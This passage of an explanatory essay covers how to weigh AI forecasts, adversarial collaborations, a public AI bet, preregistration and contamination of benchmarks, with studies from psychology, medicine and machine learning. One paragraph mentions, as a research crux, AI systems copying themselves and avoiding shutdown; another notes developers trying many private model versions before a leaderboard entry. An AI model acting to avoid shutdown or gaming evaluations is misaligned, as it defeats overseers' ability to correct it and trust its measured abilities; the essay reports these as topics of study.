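| AI experts | Too slow | Usually none | Depends on employer and theory |
| Superforecasters | Slower still | None | A reputation for accuracy |
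| Current trend | Hard for individuals to beat in the 2022 tournament | None | Nothing, though someone chooses which trend to extend |

Suppose a company leader says a capability is six months away, an expert panel says 36 months, and the current trend implies 12. A geometric average suits these estimates because it treats doubling and halving as errors of equal size. Multiplying the three numbers and taking the cube root gives about 14 months. Without the leader's estimate, the geometric average is about 21 months.

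The listener could instead correct the forecasts before averaging them. Doubling the leader's six months, a correction in the middle of Todd's suggested range, gives 12. If similar panels have recently expected things to take twice as long as they did, halving the panel's figure gives 18. The geometric average of 12, 18 and 12 is again about 14 months, because the two corrections cancel. Correcting only the leader's forecast would give about 17 months, which is further from the fully corrected answer than the uncorrected average is.

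These corrections come from short-term forecasts and are almost useless for forecasts that span decades. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis said that AGI might arrive in five to ten years. If AGI could take up to three times as long, as Todd's range allows, the forecast covers 2030 to 2055, which includes the LEAP experts' median of 2050. Forecasts that seem to conflict may be compatible after allowing for realistic error.

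For a distant date, it is better to give each competing view its own weight. LEAP's experts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If the company leaders' view implies 95% under the same definition, a listener who thinks that view has a one-in-four chance of being right should put the probability at (0.75 × 20%) + (0.25 × 95%), or about 39%. With a one-in-ten chance, the result is about 28%. Even a listener who heavily discounts the leaders' view ends up well above the panel's figure, because the two forecasts are so far apart.

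The weights should change as forecasts come due. Anthropic's date of early 2027 is close, and its definition is clear enough for a rough test. Suppose the chance that such a system exists by the end of March 2027 is 70% under the leaders' view and 5% under the panel's. A listener who started with a 25% weight on the leaders' view should lower it to about 10% if the system doesn't exist by then, and raise it to about 82% if it does.

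## How to get opposing researchers to agree on a test

Forecasts about AGI can take years to check, and published tests often have flaws that an opponent would have spotted in advance. Researchers who disagree can catch many of those flaws by designing a test together, which is called an adversarial collaboration. They agree on the test and on what each result would mean before anyone collects data. Each side can object to a weak baseline or a small computing budget while there is still time to change it, so the researchers' stakes in their own approaches have less influence on the result.

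### Linda the bank teller

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most judged that Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging by resemblance, since Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller.

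Ralph Hertwig argued that the wording caused some of these errors. When people are asked how many of 100 women like Linda are "bank tellers and active feminists", some might count everyone in either group, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who aren't colleagues. Kahneman disagreed, and the two designed three experiments together. Barbara Mellers served as arbiter, the neutral person who collects the data and settles disputes.

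In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) describe how they found a wording for which Hertwig and Kahneman predicted different results. Hertwig expected the error to disappear with the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is hard to read as including people who belong to only one of the groups. Kahneman expected it to remain. Each student estimated only one of the phrases, and the experiments differed in how many unrelated descriptions, such as "high school teachers", the student also had to estimate.

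| Average estimate out of 100 women | One unrelated description | None | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Feminist bank tellers, worded with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Feminist bank tellers, worded with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment included one unrelated description, and its result favored Kahneman. Each side could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig removed the unrelated description, and the error disappeared with the wording "and are", as he had predicted. Kahneman added five descriptions, and the error returned.

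Nobody had expected the unrelated descriptions to matter so much, and Kahneman wrote that Hertwig's result "came as a complete surprise to me". Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override their sense of resemblance. They still disagreed about why the unrelated descriptions had this effect. Hertwig pointed out that adding the five descriptions had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the one for "and are". Kahneman thought that people read a phrase more analytically when it stands alone, and suggested repeating the experiment with distracted participants.

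Later evidence favours Kahneman on the wording, though not on everything. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2021 replication with mixed results. That study found the error again for Linda, with no support for the ambiguity explanation, but did not find the error for a second character, James.

### The steps

Mellers and her co-authors presented their method as new. In an *Erratum* (2001), the journal acknowledged that Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already settled a dispute in a similar way, with Edwin Locke's help. The Mellers article (2001) is still the usual starting point because it includes a protocol. The steps below follow that protocol, with one addition from later practice.

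1. Each side states the other's view in terms the other accepts. The 2001 protocol does not mention this, but it exposes disagreements that are only about words.
2. The two sides look for a question on which they predict different results, and identify results that would change their minds at least a little.
3. They choose an arbiter whom both trust. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
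4. They agree on the method. If they dispute someone's unpublished data, they repeat that study as part of the test.
5. They write down what each result would mean, especially the results they don't expect, and the arbiter keeps the record.
6. They run the test quickly, to agreed deadlines. They assume that it will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one further experiment.
7. They publish together. If they still disagree, each side writes its own discussion, and the arbiter limits the length.

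The fifth step does the most to limit the influence of a researcher's stake, because people who dislike a result can easily misremember what they said it would mean. The limit on further experiments also matters. Hertwig and Kahneman each proposed a further experiment and each got the result he had predicted, so without a limit, both sides could keep adding experiments under conditions that suited them.

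### Twenty-two people on AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in April and May 2023 to study a disagreement from its 2022 tournament. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried group were all experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

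After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the groups were almost as far apart as before. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate did not cause all of this fall, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

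Participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

A question can matter a great deal to someone and still most likely leave them close to where they started. In an example from the study, a worried participant starts at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of turning out "yes". The participant's estimate would fall to 6.2% after a "yes" and rise to 29.7% after a "no". The weighted average, (0.2 × 6.2%) + (0.8 × 29.7%), has to equal the original 25%, because someone who expected to end up lower should already be lower.

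Measuring disagreement in percentage points also hides large relative changes in the sceptics' estimates. A sceptic whose estimate rose from 0.12% to 1.2% would consider the risk ten times as likely but would close only about one point of a 20-point gap.

The study was more successful at identifying what the groups disagreed about. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. Evidence of progress in many AI capabilities, such as a benchmark score, would therefore have done little to settle the argument. The groups differed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median answers of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. The worried group estimated a 40% chance of some very bad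 outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics estimated 30%.

One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a peer's change of mind would signal new evidence. It also means that people in the same camp may change their views together.

### Two theories of consciousness

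The Cogitate Consortium ran a far larger adversarial collaboration between supporters of two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes aware of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. In integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole, and supporters expect the relevant network to be mostly at the back of the brain.

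In *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) laid out the possible results and what each combination would mean for the theories. They also identified in advance which negative results would count for less because a limitation of the methods might explain them.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people. They looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded their brain activity in one of three ways. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

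| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Predicted the front as well as the back. The front revealed the type of image, but mostly not which way it faced. | Predicted the back, with the front adding nothing. The results agreed. |
| How long does the activity last? | Predicted a burst in the front when the image appears and another when it disappears. The later burst was missing. | Predicted activity at the back for as long as the image is visible. The results agreed, except for the direction the image faced. |
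| Which areas synchronise? | Predicted brief synchrony between the front and areas that respond to particular images. The planned analysis did not find it, but an exploratory one did. | Predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back. Neither analysis found it. |

Supporters of integrated information theory responded that the results supported their main claim, that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. They suggested that the lasting synchrony was missing because too few electrodes were in the right place, with only 12 in the early visual areas compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues accept that this could be the reason. The workspace theory's missing burst is harder to explain away, because the same methods detected such bursts in visual areas. That theory's supporters have published their own interpretation of the data, according to *Beyond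 Cortical Signatures*.

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* calls the result "effectively a draw".

The test did not end the dispute. The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, who has a rival theory of consciousness, reviewed the study and concluded that it did not meaningfully test the theories. Lau then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 people, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. But Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, praised it and said the best one could hope for was that "other people may change their minds".

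Seth's standard is the right one for an outsider. Before the study, a reader had two groups of experts, each with its own supporting experiments. The study added a list of failed predictions that the experts had agreed beforehand were important. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan further tests of both theories in monkeys and mice, described in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

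### What participants think they gained

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, a quarter said that neither had, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side, but five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough.

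The researchers were much more positive about the work itself. Most thought it was better than their other research, and none thought it was worse. They found it harder than an ordinary project, mainly because they had to agree on definitions and methods, but when asked about conflict, they most often said there had been none. Twenty-seven would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions. Some became more suspicious of their own field, including one who had become convinced that many experiments "are designed in ways which are conducive to supporting an argument".

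This is weak evidence that adversarial collaboration usually works. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so researchers who gave up are missing from the sample. Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark also have a stake in the method, since they take part in such projects and recommend them. But they report the selection problem plainly, and an advocate would be unlikely to invent the finding that nobody conceded defeat.

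The respondents mainly advised researchers to choose opponents who are willing to learn, appoint a neutral arbiter and write everything down. They also recommended including junior researchers, who have less invested in either theory.

Language models may reduce the work in the early steps. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes two camps that disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Language models extracted each camp's claims from the published debate, organised the points of conflict and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined into two preregistered experiments. People overestimated minority faces most when those faces also belonged to a minority in their own community, and the two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

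The study, published in June 2026, did not compare this process with an unassisted one, so the models may not have caused the agreement. The team also suggests that an AI tool can serve as an impartial observer, but this would be harder to accept in a dispute about language models, because the tool's developer would have a stake in the answer. Each side could still use a model to draft proposals, as long as people from both sides check them.

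### The Marcus and Brundage bet

A public bet is a smaller version of the same idea, because two people who disagree must name a result, a date and someone to judge it. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made one with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years there. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film, know when to laugh, explain its characters and plot twists, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
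2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by working with a non-expert.
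7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human help.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human help.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks should not need ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring is allowed. Each should be feasible with modest resources, with a suggested limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel that both men accept will have wide discretion to decide the outcome.

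They have already clarified some terms. Obituaries must match the length and quality of those in The New York Times. After a mathematician objected to the last task, they restricted it to proofs that build on existing computer-readable libraries and set the pass mark at 20 out of 20.

In December 2026 the bet is still open, with about a year to run. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that Marcus had predicted no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He told an audience in Dubai that month, December 2026, that AGI will not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

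Some of the tasks look much easier than they did in 2024. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's unfamiliar puzzle games are strong evidence that AI could pass the video-game task, though those games are simpler than most commercial ones. But even if AI passes every other task, Brundage still needs one of the books, the screenplays or the scientific discoveries. The AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem might count as a discovery. The judges would have to decide whether a result in mathematics can be "Nobel-caliber", whether this one was paradigm-shifting and how much people had helped.

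### What the odds reveal

The loser of the bet donates to a charity that the winner chooses. Marcus would give $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. Both have promised to give their full amounts whoever wins, so the winner decides where all $22,000 goes.

Brundage is therefore risking control of $20,000 to gain control of $2,000. If nothing else mattered to him, he should accept only if he thought his chance of winning was at least 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or 91%. If the ten tasks were equally hard and independent of one another, a 91% chance of winning would require about an 89% chance on each.

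We can infer almost nothing about Marcus's confidence from the same odds, because he should accept if he thinks he has more than a 9% chance of winning. He might be 10% sure or 99% sure. The two men later added a note asking readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance, so by their estimate he had a good deal.

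Even the 91% figure for Brundage is uncertain, because he probably cares about more than the payout. A bet attracts attention, and someone known for expecting rapid progress may accept poor odds to show conviction. People can also bet against their own beliefs as insurance. An employee with $1 million of shares in an AI company might bet $20,000 that progress will stall, expecting to lose but wanting some compensation if the shares fall. A listener would learn more if both parties also published their probabilities.

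A bet at least makes it awkward for the loser to deny having been wrong. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that within 25 years science would work out how the brain produces consciousness. Scientific American reports that Koch conceded in June 2023, at the conference where the Cogitate team first presented its results. But the bet was about the progress of a whole field, so Koch could concede without abandoning integrated information theory, which he favours.

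### How these tests fail

Vague terms can make a test useless. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would have "displaced humans" if people deferred to AI advisers that served their interests. One participant might say yes and another no, and they could then give dates centuries apart while expecting the same future. "Nobel-caliber" is similarly vague. A wide-ranging panel can settle such questions at the end, but by then each side knows which answer it needs. The two sides could instead ask the judges to rule on several borderline examples at the start.

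A test is also uninformative if both sides expect the same result. If a language-model advocate and a critic each think a model has a 90% chance of passing, a pass favours neither view. People with other views might also have made the same prediction. The psychologist Joel Snyder raised this objection to the Cogitate study, and Ferrante and colleagues accept that other theories share some of the predictions. When theories share a prediction, a correct result gives little support to any one of them, though a wrong result still counts against the theory being tested.

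Finally, the losing side can reinterpret the result. Ferrante and colleagues foresaw that theorists might change their claims about where consciousness occurs in the brain while keeping the mathematical core of the theory. Some reinterpretations are fair, since twelve electrodes may be too few and the protocol had allowed for such limits. Supporters of integrated information theory also objected that the team had relaxed a planned rule for choosing electrodes, and Ferrante and colleagues replied that a stricter choice gave similar results. Outsiders can judge such exchanges only because they have a dated record of the plan. An objection deserves more weight if the losing side raised it before seeing the data.

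Some tests never start because one side refuses. Isch and colleagues suspect that researchers who doubt their own theory are especially reluctant to take part. They suggest recruiting others who support the theory but have less to lose. Refusal is only weak evidence of doubt, since a good test takes months and a researcher may have better uses for the time.

### A draft test for language models and world models

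Suppose an advocate of language models and an advocate of world models want to settle part of their dispute. The figures below are illustrative, and the two sides would negotiate the actual ones.

The researchers begin by stating each other's views. The language-model advocate believes that general-purpose language models already know enough about space and force to plan physical work. The world-model advocate believes that these models learn too little about how objects move, and that a system trained to predict physical change will do better with unfamiliar objects. Neither statement uses the phrase "understanding the physical world", because the researchers could argue indefinitely about what it means.

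In the test, a robot arm must complete 200 household jobs, such as moving a stack of odd-shaped dishes without toppling it or pouring rice into a narrow jar. Both systems control the same arm through the same software and get one attempt at each job. The arbiter, a robotics laboratory with no funding from either side, chooses the jobs and keeps them secret. Two people score videos of the attempts without knowing which system controlled the arm.

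The language-model team may use any publicly sold general-purpose model, but may not train it further on robot data. The other team's system must choose actions by predicting their effects on the objects, and may use a language model only to read the instructions. The language model may write programs, including a physics simulation. The advocates need to agree on this rule now, because Apple's researchers and their critics disagreed over a similar question about programs in the Tower of Hanoi. The arbiter will also repeat 50 jobs without simulations, to help show where any success came from.

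Each team has $250,000 and ten person-weeks to adapt its system. It then has $5 of computing and five minutes for each job. The teams sign the terms by 1 March 2027 and stop changing their systems on 1 September. The arbiter publishes the results by 1 December, whatever they are.

**Interpretation.** Before the test, each advocate gives a probability for each possible result.

| World-model system's lead in jobs completed | Language-model advocate's forecast | World-model advocate's forecast | Agreed meaning |
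|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points or more | 10% | 60% | The language-model advocate accepts that language models sold in 2027 are worse at planning this kind of work. |
| Between 5 and 15 points | 30% | 30% | Neither side claims a win, and the arbiter runs 400 more jobs. |
| 5 points or less, or behind | 60% | 10% | The world-model advocate accepts that language models plan this kind of work about as well or better. |

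The thresholds come from the margin of error. If each system completes about half of the 200 jobs, the difference between them is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. So a measured lead of 15 points makes a true lead of zero unlikely, and a measured lead of 5 makes a true lead of 15 unlikely. With 600 jobs, the margin would fall to about 6 points.

An outsider can use the forecasts to work out how much the result should change their mind. A lead of 15 points or more would favour the world-model advocate's view by a likelihood ratio of 6 (60 ÷ 10), so someone who began undecided between the two views should end up 86% confident in it. A lead of 5 points or less would leave them 14% confident in it, and a result in between would leave them at 50%.

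The two also agree on which objections to the result they will accept. If the arm breaks down in more than 5% of attempts, the arbiter repeats the test. If both systems complete more than 90% of the jobs, or both complete fewer than 10%, the result doesn't count because the jobs were too easy or too hard to separate them. Neither side may later blame the budget or the choice of robot, since both had the chance to object before the test.

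Testing once can't show what further scaling will do, so the advocates agree to repeat the test in December 2028 with new objects and the latest systems. The language-model advocate predicts that any lead for world models will have at least halved by then, and the world-model advocate predicts that it won't.

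## What preregistration can and cannot correct

The draft test for language models and world models needs an opponent who will help write the rules. Researchers without one can still preregister their hypotheses, methods and analysis. This limits how much their stake in an approach can bias their handling of the results. It does much less to prevent bias in earlier choices, such as which question to ask and which rival to test against.

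### Registrations, analysis plans and registered reports

Preregistration can mean three commitments of different strength. A trial registration is an entry in a public database that names a trial and describes its patients and main outcome. A preregistered analysis plan also fixes the statistical tests, the rules for excluding data and what each result will mean. In a registered report, before the researchers collect any data, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study.

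| Commitment | Bias it blocks | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Hiding a whole trial or changing its main outcome without leaving a trace | Choosing the most flattering analysis of the registered outcome |
| Preregistered analysis plan | Trying many analyses and reporting the best one | Searching before writing the plan, or never publishing the result |
| Registered report | Rejecting or shelving a study because its result disappoints | Asking an easy question, or using a weak comparator that reviewers miss |

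A registration or plan works only if someone compares it with the finished paper. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a study that compared the two for clinical trials and found that 13% had reported exactly the outcomes they registered. Most had left out registered outcomes and added new ones. In a set of psychology experiments with public plans, about 70% of the papers did not report at least one outcome the researchers had measured.

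Registered reports leave less for the reader to check. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal guarantees publication if the authors follow the agreed methods, and an editor must approve even minor changes. Reviewers can also object to a comparator while the authors can still replace it. Over 300 journals now offer the format. It doesn't seem to make research less novel. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers judged registered reports to be as novel as ordinary papers on similar topics, and more rigorous.

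### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, were registered in advance.

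Registration could have caused this drop by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. A useless drug tested on ten unrelated outcomes has a 40% chance of looking significant on at least one of them at the usual 5% level. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to make those their main outcomes, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have counted as successes, which is close to the rate before 2000.

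But every registered trial was recent, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot call the link causal.

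They found less support for other explanations. Trials used placebos about equally often in both periods, so the later treatments were not being compared with tougher alternatives. Companies had not withdrawn either, since 23 of the 25 later trials received money or medicines from industry.

Another possibility is that the earlier trials had easier targets, such as lowering blood pressure rather than preventing deaths. Roughly sorting Kaplan and Irvin's list by main outcome suggests that this doesn't explain the drop. Among trials whose main outcome was illness or death, 7 of the 14 early ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

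Registration probably did reduce false successes. The sponsorship effect in Oostrom's psychiatric trials also shrank after journals began to require registration. But the size of the drop is a poor guide to other fields, because 8% is low even for big modern trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

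### Registered reports in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Among the ordinary papers, 96% found support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

When 96% of results are positive, each one is very weak evidence. Suppose half of the hypotheses that psychologists test are true. Even if every true hypothesis produced a positive result, false ones would have to produce one 92% of the time. A positive result would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.92, or 1.09, and would raise a reader's belief from 50% to at most 52%. In registered reports, 44% of results are positive. If false hypotheses produce positive results only 5% of the time in these reports, true ones must do so 83% of the time. The ratio is then about 17, and belief rises to 94%.

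This calculation assumes that both groups of papers test equally plausible hypotheses, and they may not. Many registered reports repeat earlier studies, some probably because people doubt the original results. An earlier version of the work, Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology*, found positive results in 36% of the registered reports that were replications and 54% of those that were original studies. Replications therefore explain some of the gap, but the rate for original studies was still far below 96%. Researchers might also save registered reports for ideas they are unsure about. Scheel and colleagues consider less publication bias and fewer false positives a plausible explanation, and the gap is so wide that these probably account for much of it.

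### Preregistering a prediction

Machine-learning researchers already have a safeguard that resembles preregistration. They train a model on one set of examples, tune it on another, and measure its accuracy once on a held-back "test set". *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes how this safeguard fails. Researchers let test examples slip into the training data, or they adjust the model after a disappointing score and test it again. They may also tune their own method more carefully than the baseline they compare it with.

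Even with a test set, researchers can also choose the question that gives the best result. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be right nearly 100% of the time, mainly because few posts get that many. Predicting the number of shares is much harder, and a model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

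The proposed solution is a two-part form. Before training, researchers record the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. After training but before the test, they record the finished model, any changes to the plan and whether they have already seen the test data.

Six doctoral students tried the form on the task of predicting depression from a survey of teenagers. All but one thought it was valuable, and it led several to settle choices they would otherwise have left open. But when asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, half described steps that involved going back to the test data. The form evidently does not make its purpose clear enough. The trial also left out the question about baselines, so it provides no evidence on whether the form would prevent weak ones.

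Hofman and colleagues warn that a researcher can preregister a poor measure of success or unrepresentative data. They also point out that careful researchers may be the most likely to preregister. If so, their better results would not show that the preregistration form works.

### When the subject is an AI model

A company can change an AI model during a study without changing the model's name. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, therefore asks researchers to record the exact version, the full text of every prompt, the settings and the computing budget. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) enforced such a rule with software that checked the version of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro after every request and stopped the run if it had changed. Under the plan for the fourth study in *Written Instructions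 Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), any recorded deviation would reduce every claim to "descriptive only". There was a deviation, and the researchers applied the rule.

Another problem is that published test questions leak into training data. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites audits that found more than 45% overlap between question-answering tests and other text, and an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly supplied hidden answers from the MMLU exam 57% of the time. Even if a study follows its preregistered plan exactly, a leaked test will measure the model's memory. Researchers can avoid this by writing new questions and keeping them private until the test is over.

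The most serious difficulty is that researchers can try another version of a test with almost no effort. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The versions differed in such things as the model, the instructions and the treatment of extreme answers, and the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could explore all of these, then preregister the version that gave the desired result, much as developers have tested many private versions of a model before entering one on a public leaderboard. Researchers using Vaccaro's form must state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, but this depends on their answering honestly.

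Some economists argue that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that it matters more in that case, because researchers can easily run many versions and report only some. Preregistration adds little when the model is public, because outsiders can rerun the test, but Vaccaro's argument holds for unreleased models, where they can't.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to preregister without relying on researchers' honesty. Researchers register their prompts and analysis, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards, which they cannot have tried in advance. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for such a model would have been about ten days.

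The team tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots were available. In the other, they compared food diaries from two consecutive days, where the later day had fewer calories only about half the time. Some combinations of prompts and settings produced a false effect on one model. On the next model, the effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The team also preregistered its own experiment, in which six of seven false effects disappeared.

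The diary result is less impressive than it looks. The team counted a false effect whenever a model chose the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, which random guessing would do about 31% of the time. About 69% of false effects would therefore disappear on the next model by chance, and 73% did. The method still protects readers from lucky results, but this task doesn't show that it protects them from deliberate tuning. The method also works only for claims about language models in general, because a claim about one named model has to be tested on that model.

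### What a registered test can still hide

Preregistration does not correct a weak comparator. A developer can register a plan to test its model against a badly configured rival, run that test, and truthfully say that it followed the plan. Registration helps here only if a competent critic reads the plan early enough to object, so it is best combined with the peer review of a registered report or an opponent in an adversarial collaboration.

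Someone may also have the power to withhold a preregistered result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The researchers registered the trial before it began and the statistical plan later, before they knew which participants had used a model. An advisory board assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two funders, one an industry body for AI companies, each had a representative on the board. The funders had no authority over the design, and there are good reasons to review research on dangerous biology before releasing it. Readers should still know that people with a stake had a say in whether the results were published.

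Developers can preregister even when they need to keep details of their tests secret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

Recent proposals for AI testing in general include *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which asks evaluators to record their expected results too. Few evaluators seem to preregister yet. According to a funding proposal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, *Evaluation Cards* found a preregistration entry for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks. The funding proposal is for a tool to address this problem, so its author gains if the figure is low. Some benchmarks may also have been preregistered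 without anyone recording it.

### Forecasts before results

Researchers can also ask people to predict a result before anyone knows it. Otherwise a surprising result soon seems obvious, and people who would have got it wrong can say they expected it. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, collected such predictions for a trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025.

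In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large public software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether AI could be used for each task. Outside experts read a detailed description of the study and predicted its result for an accuracy-based payment of up to $50 or $100.

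| Source | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, before the results | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, before the results | 38% less |
| Programmers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 with it. The programmers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but even after finishing them, they believed AI had saved time. Their testimony would have misled a listener, even though they had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

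A stake in AI doesn't explain the experts' mistake either, since the economists were as wrong as the machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at AI companies. Cutting the machine-learning experts' forecast by a third would have left a time saving of about 25%, which is still in the wrong direction. METR, like other organisations that study threats from AI, arguably had a stake in the opposite of what it found.

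The result was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% more time. It was also narrow, because the programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might save time on unfamiliar or smaller projects, and that better models might soon help even these programmers.

### What METR's later work changed

METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the ten programmers who had also been in the first study took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

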